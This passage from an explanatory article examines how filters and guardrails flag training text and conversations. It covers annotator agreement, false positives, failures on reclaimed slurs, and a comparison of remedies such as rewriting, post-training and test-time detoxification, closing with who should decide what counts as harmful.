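Two linguistics students, a man and a woman, annotated 500 of the sentences. They decided whether to remove each one and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which sounds high. But if most sentences deserve keeping, two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

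$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. Two people who each kept 83% of sentences at random would agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or 0.46, the value the team reports. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so the students agreed only moderately.

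The students' reasons show how much filtering decisions depend on who makes them. They kept an advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented, but they would have removed other adult advertisements because those treated women as goods. They also kept a claim that Democrats use asylum to bring in foreign voters, because removing it would lose a political viewpoint. All three guardrails had flagged this claim, and many people would call it a prejudiced conspiracy theory.

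The team deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% and 91.3% are not error rates for flagged text in general. The guardrails are also meant for checking chatbot conversations, where an escort advertisement may break the rules even if it does no harm in a corpus. The result is good evidence that people and these systems often disagree, but weak evidence of how often the systems are wrong.

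If harmful text is rare, most of the text that even a fairly accurate system flags will be harmless. In *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones. If 100 out of 10,000 posts were harmful and these rates held, the model would flag about 81 harmful posts and 960 harmless ones, so 92% of its flags would be mistakes.

### Whether newer moderators understand context

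With Perspective API closing, many platforms are moving to language models, which should be better at judging context. Hu tested several on the same balanced set of about 1,400 items and found they made opposite errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than general models, though several missed more harm of kinds their documentation didn't cover.

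Reclaimed slurs are harder for filters to judge, because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with those members, and all eight did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.

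Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. Some of the measured disagreement comes from the test itself, because several moderation systems can only label a post unsafe, and the researchers counted that label as derogatory. But the general models also failed, even though they could directly classify a post as derogatory or not.

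### Comparing the remedies

Developers can act on the training text, on the model's later training, or on each answer.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removing text | What the model learns | Loses harmless text, and restoring it means retraining |
| Labelling or rewriting text | How the model learns about harmful views | Needs another model to process the text, which adds errors of its own |
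| Adding text by under-represented groups | How well the model knows their language and lives | Someone must find or commission the text and get permission |
| Post-training | How the model usually answers | Needs new examples or ratings, and may need repeating for each model |
| Correction during generation | The answer in progress | Needs extra computing for every answer |

Removing toxic text from training data reduces toxic output but makes models worse at recognising abuse. Maini and colleagues' models complied with fewer harmful requests when the training text also included rewritten versions of unsafe documents.

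Arnett and colleagues propose matching the treatment to the severity of the text. They add up each passage's 0-to-3 scores for violence and the four kinds of bias. Passages that total 4 to 6, or that score 3 in one category and 0 in the rest, get a content warning. A language model rewrites passages that total 7 or more. To speed up scoring, they trained a small classifier that scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, compared with almost three and a half hours for Llama 3.1. They didn't train a language model on the resulting text, so the scheme's benefit is untested. Rewriting could also remove a reclaimed word or make a historical source misleadingly polite.

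When filters make a group's writing scarcer, the most direct remedy is to add more of it, but the evidence that this helps is indirect. Training on gender-swapped sentences made a small model less biased, and training on documents about well-behaved AI systems improved larger models' choices, but neither experiment used writing by a marginalised group. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, so even a modest amount of new text would considerably increase the amount in the dataset.

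Post-training can greatly reduce open abuse in a model's output without removing anything from the corpus, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that leaving some toxic text in may even make this easier. Post-training has been much less effective at reducing covert prejudice, such as Llama 3's bias against African American English.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, instead correct each answer as the model generates it. They represent the prompt as a table of numbers *X* and score the toxicity Φ of the model's continuation. They then make *N* small random changes *U* to the prompt, each scaled by a small number μ, and generate a new continuation for each one:

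$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Changes that made the continuation more toxic count positively and those that made it less toxic count negatively, so *g* points towards more toxicity. The program moves the prompt's numbers in the opposite direction. It repeats this until the score falls below 0.5, usually fewer than four times.

This method reduced toxicity in several open models without retraining them. But with ten random changes, the model has to generate ten extra continuations each round. The method also depends entirely on the toxicity scorer. If the scorer rates a friendly greeting in African American English as toxic, the method will push the model away from that dialect, as the older methods did.

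### When to filter and when to keep the text

The case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Arnett and colleagues point out that developers of these models can't put a guardrail between the model and its users, and that other people have quickly undone such models' safety training. A model that has learned less abuse is also less toxic when other safeguards fail.

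Low overall removal rates also favour filtering, but they can hide a large loss for a small group. Removing less than 1% of mentions of people may seem acceptable if it makes a model less abusive. However, C4's word list removed 42% of the documents in a dialect that was already rare. People using the finished model can't see which pages are missing, but they can notice when a guardrail refuses a request, and its developer can fix the rule without retraining the model.

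Keeping most of the text and training how the model responds therefore seems better for a chatbot a company runs itself. The developer could still assess whole pages, remove those that clearly exist to promote hatred, and label or rewrite doubtful ones. Stricter filtering is easier to justify for an open-weight model, provided the developer checks the removed text by group and dialect. Word lists are hard to defend in either case, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against them for web text. No one has compared all these remedies on the same large model while measuring both abuse and the effects on minority speech, so this is a judgement about risks that researchers have mostly measured separately.

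### Who should decide what counts as harmful

Developers now make most of these decisions. They know their products and have to answer for failures, but their categories reflect their own concerns. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, more than a fifth of Qwen3Guard's "unsafe" verdicts were for politically sensitive topics, while over two-thirds of Llama Guard's concerned privacy or intellectual property. A 2026 survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, cites a warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which the outlook built into one dominant model shapes moderation around the world.

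A shared standard would make a guardrail's rules easier to inspect, but researchers give different sources for the rules in Llama Guard 3. Chance and Chang say that its categories come from MLCommons, whose working group includes companies, academics and civil society. Stranisci and colleagues trace them to Meta's usage policy. If researchers who study the system disagree about this, users are unlikely to know whom to hold responsible.

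Another approach is to let each platform or community write its own rules. Google's ShieldGemma, for example, takes its policy from the prompt. This suits a forum whose members use reclaimed words among themselves, but it could also let a hateful forum define hatred narrowly. The reclaimed-slur tests also suggest that a model may not follow a better definition even when given one.

Stranisci and colleagues argue that developers should consult members of the affected groups about how training data represents them. Members of a group are best placed to say whether a word demeans them or expresses pride, but they don't all agree, which is why the dataset behind Chance and Chang's test keeps every annotator's answer. A developer who consults a few representatives may hear only one side.

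These positions are easier to reconcile if different people decide different questions. Legislatures and courts should set the limits on incitement, since those limits bind everyone. Members of a group should have the most say over whether a use of language demeans them, and any disagreements among them should be recorded. Developers should decide what their own products will say, but they should publish their rules and how often their filters flag each group, so that outsiders can challenge them.

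Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model generally shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even where members of a group safely can, because it has no identity of its own. A developer could follow that rule and still keep those members' writing in the training corpus and let them use the words when they talk to the chatbot.
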